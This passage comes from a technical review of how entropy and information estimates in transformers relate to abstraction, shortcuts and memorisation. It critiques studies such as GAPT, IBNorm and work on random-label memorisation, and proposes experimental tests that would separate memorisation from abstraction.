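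The curves changing together in two tasks does not establish that one change causes the other. Earlier work on small classifiers found some networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed while overfitting. The exact input information in these transformers should also be constant, so the measured fall must reflect representations clustering at the estimator's resolution.

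The permutation task would allow a much stricter test, because the ideal abstraction has a known size. There are 120 × 120 pairs of permutations, so the input entropy is 13.8 bits. Each product comes from 120 different pairs. A representation that kept only the product would have 6.9 bits of input information, all of it about the label. If input information fell to 6.9 bits while label information stayed at 6.9, the network would have merged all the pairs with the same product and no others. A fall in input information alone could also mean that it had merged pairs with different products.

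A representation can also become simpler because the model relies on a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on film reviews that contained either positive or negative adjectives. The adjectives agreed with the label in a chosen fraction of the training reviews, but this correlation did not hold in the validation data. As the fraction rose, validation accuracy fell. The entropy of individual neurons in the last two layers also fell, with a particularly sharp drop when the adjectives always agreed with the label. Using low entropy as the only measure of abstraction would therefore rank the model that had learned least about sentiment as the most abstract.

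Networks that memorised individual examples had higher entropy than networks that generalised. Falling entropy is therefore some evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't distinguish abstraction from a shortcut.

A model can also acquire an abstraction while its representations become more complex. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed a masked language model during training and found a general trend towards compression, interrupted by what it calls a distinct memorisation phase as the model acquired syntax. The information bottleneck literature uses "memorisation" to mean a phase of growing complexity, and the term does not distinguish between seen and unseen examples. The same caution applies to the n-gram "memorization" that Li and colleagues found during the expansion of Pythia models.

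### Forcing a model to compress

If compression improves generalisation, training a model to compress more should improve its predictions on new text. In *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, Yu (2025) first looked for compression in ordinary pretraining and then added it to the training objective.

Yu trained a 12-layer GPT model on 0.73 billion tokens of web text and computed two gradients at every step. One was for the prediction loss L, the other for the matrix-based entropy S of the representations. A small training step of size η along −∇L changes the entropy by about

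ΔS ≈ −η ∇L · ∇S.

Yu calls a training step that lowers the loss compression if it also lowers the entropy, and memorisation if it raises the entropy. The cosine between the gradients of the loss and the entropy is positive in the first case and negative in the second. It changed sign repeatedly during training, while the entropy declined overall. The changes were stronger and more frequent in attention weights than in feed-forward weights, and they did not come at regular intervals in any layer.

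These sign changes may be noise rather than cycles. Yu also found that loss gradients from different batches agreed less and less as training went on. Yu describes this as an increasing signal-to-noise ratio, but lower agreement between batches means a lower ratio. When the gradients are noisy and their average cosine is near zero, the sign will often change by chance. Averaging over many more batches at each step would show whether the changes persist. Yu also applies the label "memorisation" to any reduction in training loss, whether or not it carries over to new text, so the label goes beyond the evidence.

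The training method, called GAPT, alternates between two objectives.

1. Minimise the prediction loss alone until it stops improving for a set number of steps.
2. Then minimise a weighted sum of the loss and the entropy.
3. Return to the first objective when the entropy stops falling, or sooner if the loss rises too far above its minimum.

Yu adopted this schedule because using the weighted sum throughout training often made the representations collapse. With GAPT, the model predicted new web text better, with loss falling from 3.31 to 3.15. Its representations were also more compressed, with entropy in the eight penalised layers 70.5 per cent lower on average. Yu notes that the gain is below 5 per cent and that the method has not been tested at larger scales.

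In a second experiment, Yu trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers of one to three digits and tested it on numbers of four to six digits. GAPT reduced the loss on the longer numbers from 4.33 to 2.82. If these losses are in nats per digit, as is usual, guessing all ten digits with equal probability would give a loss of 2.30. The model trained with GAPT would then still be worse than guessing, so its lower loss would reflect less confidence in wrong answers more than an ability to multiply longer numbers. Yu also reports that performance on the longer numbers was unstable across training runs.

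Yu's theoretical argument does not connect these results to abstraction either. It bounds the gap between training and test error by a term proportional to 2^(αH(R)), where H(R) is the Shannon entropy of a layer. The proof requires α to be large enough that 2^(αH(R)) is at least the number of distinct representations. If a layer keeps every input distinct, training changes neither this number nor the Shannon entropy. GAPT lowers matrix-based entropy, a different quantity to which the proof does not apply.

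*IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) built compression into the network's design. Its normalisation layers first pull each activation towards the mean of its vector, then restore a standard spread. If r is an activation's distance from the mean, the three versions replace it with r/λ, ln(1 + r/λ) or tanh(r/λ), where λ sets the strength. The last two shrink large deviations proportionally more than small ones. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Llama models of up to a billion parameters from scratch and averaged the models' scores on six benchmarks.

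| Model | Ordinary layer normalisation (%) | r/λ (%) | ln(1 + r/λ) (%) | tanh(r/λ) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 18.86 | 19.94 | 20.67 | 20.12 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 19.22 | 20.76 | 21.24 | 20.80 |
| Llama, 60 million | 19.20 | 19.97 | 20.55 | 20.25 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 20.53 | 20.67 | 21.59 | 21.62 |

The first version, which is linear, is an accidental control. It divides all deviations by the same number and then restores the spread, which changes nothing except through a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It should therefore perform like ordinary layer normalisation, yet it scored 0.14 to 1.54 points higher, so differences of this size can evidently arise without any compression. The two nonlinear versions beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.46 points in all six language models tested, so compression may still have a small benefit. In the smaller GPT-2,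 the logarithmic version's entire gain over ordinary normalisation comes from one test of instruction following.

More compression did not always help. Doubling λ from 4 to 8 in the logarithmic version of the smallest Llama lowered its score from 20.55 to 18.81 per cent, below the score with ordinary normalisation. Both interventions suggest that moderate compression can help a little, but neither included a comparison of inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, so the benefit could also come from easier optimisation.

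### Tests that separate the readings

Suppose that an estimate falls at some layer during training. The following tests can help to establish why.

| Test | If the layer has become more abstract | If the model has memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Give some training examples random labels | Their vectors stay with their true class | Their vectors move towards the assigned class |
| Repeat some training passages | The estimate changes equally for repeated and new passages | The estimate changes mainly for repeated passages |
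| Compare paraphrases | Paraphrases move closer together than sentences with similar words and different meanings | The wording seen in training becomes easier to predict, but its paraphrases do not |
| Use a held-out distribution | A probe trained on one source also works on another | The probe works only on text like the training data |
| Force compression | Predictions on new text improve | Predictions on new text do not improve |

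#### Random labels

A model can fit random labels only by memorising them, so they provide the clearest test of memorisation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. They scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to produce the wrong answers from its training data only after step 5,000. At the end of training, it still solved new sums almost perfectly.

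The correct answers remained detectable inside the model even after it had memorised the wrong ones. At layer 2, the logit lens produced the correct digit for about 50 per cent of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10 per cent. At layer 3, these figures were about 0 and 100 per cent.

This experiment supports part of the late-layer interpretation, since the memorised answers appeared in the late layers. But as the model recalled those answers, the information that the output matrix could read about the training labels rose in the last layers, when it was expected to fall. Only the information about the correct answers fell. The direction of a curve for mislabelled examples therefore depends on which of the two labels is Y, so that choice has to be stated.

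In a second task, the model answered questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed the linearly readable trace of the mentor from the vectors, the model became substantially worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though it could have memorised them without working out who the mentor was. The drop was especially large when they removed the trace at layer 2. The same layer can therefore carry out intermediate steps that serve both memorisation and generalisation.

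Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran a broader test. They fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 12 classification tasks after changing 15 per cent of the labels. To locate the memorisation, they replaced some layers with the corresponding layers from a model trained on the original labels. Replacing a single layer usually reversed less than 15 per cent of the memorised labels. In the two cases they examined most closely, reversing all of them required replacing seven to ten layers.

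Early layers generally mattered more for memorisation than late ones. The vectors of mislabelled examples moved gradually from their true class to the assigned one, and for many tasks this shift began in the first layers. Late layers played a larger role in tasks that the model generalised well. This fits Du and colleagues' result, because their model had learned addition almost perfectly. A layer's depth alone therefore does not determine whether it memorises.

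#### Held-out strings

Wang and colleagues tracked both kinds of learning over a million training steps. At first, the number of bits their models needed fell for both training and held-out strings, until it approached the 20.9-bit baseline. The smallest model stayed near the baseline. In the two larger models, the number of bits then fell below the baseline for training strings and rose above it for held-out strings, most strongly in the largest model. By the definition above, this is memorisation, and it made generalisation worse.

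In a second artificial language, tokens of category M were always followed by tokens of category N. After 300 steps, the largest model also predicted N when given the average of all M embeddings, a point in the embedding space that no token occupied. Late in a run of 500,000 steps, it gave N a very low probability at that point, although it still usually predicted N after real M tokens. The model no longer generalised from the M tokens to the region around them.

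The order here is the opposite of grokking, in which memorisation comes first. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which measures how much specific data a model can store, also puts memorisation first, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. In Wang and colleagues' own models, generalisation began at the start of training. The order evidently depends on the task and the training setup, so we cannot tell from a phase's place in the sequence whether it is memorisation or abstraction. Wang and colleagues' language would be a good test of the information estimates, since the point at which training strings pass the baseline is known.

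#### Repeated passages and paraphrases

The existing evidence on passages that models reproduce word for word is more about which layers are involved than about information curves. Dankers and Titov review work on a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model in which the lower layers mattered most for reproducing 50-token passages. They also describe evidence that BERT and GPT-2 retrieve facts and idioms in early layers, while later layers raise the model's confidence. Neither finding fits the idea that memorisation happens mainly in the last layers.

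Pythia's data order is known, so a researcher could test for memorisation directly by comparing passages that occur many times between two checkpoints with similar passages that never occur in the training data. If the estimated input information falls equally for both sets, memory of the repeated passages cannot explain the fall. If it changes only for the repeated passages, and the loss also drops much further on them than on the unseen ones, memorisation is the better explanation. Both sets need the same number of n-grams of each frequency, because small groups inflate the estimates.

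Paraphrases test abstraction more directly. One could run Rizwan and colleagues' sentence sets through a series of checkpoints and measure how often, at each layer, a sentence's vector is closer to its paraphrase's than to that of a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. If this rate rises as Conklin and colleagues' estimate of input information falls, the layer is losing wording details that don't affect meaning. If the rate stays the same as the estimate falls, the vectors have contracted without becoming more abstract in this sense.
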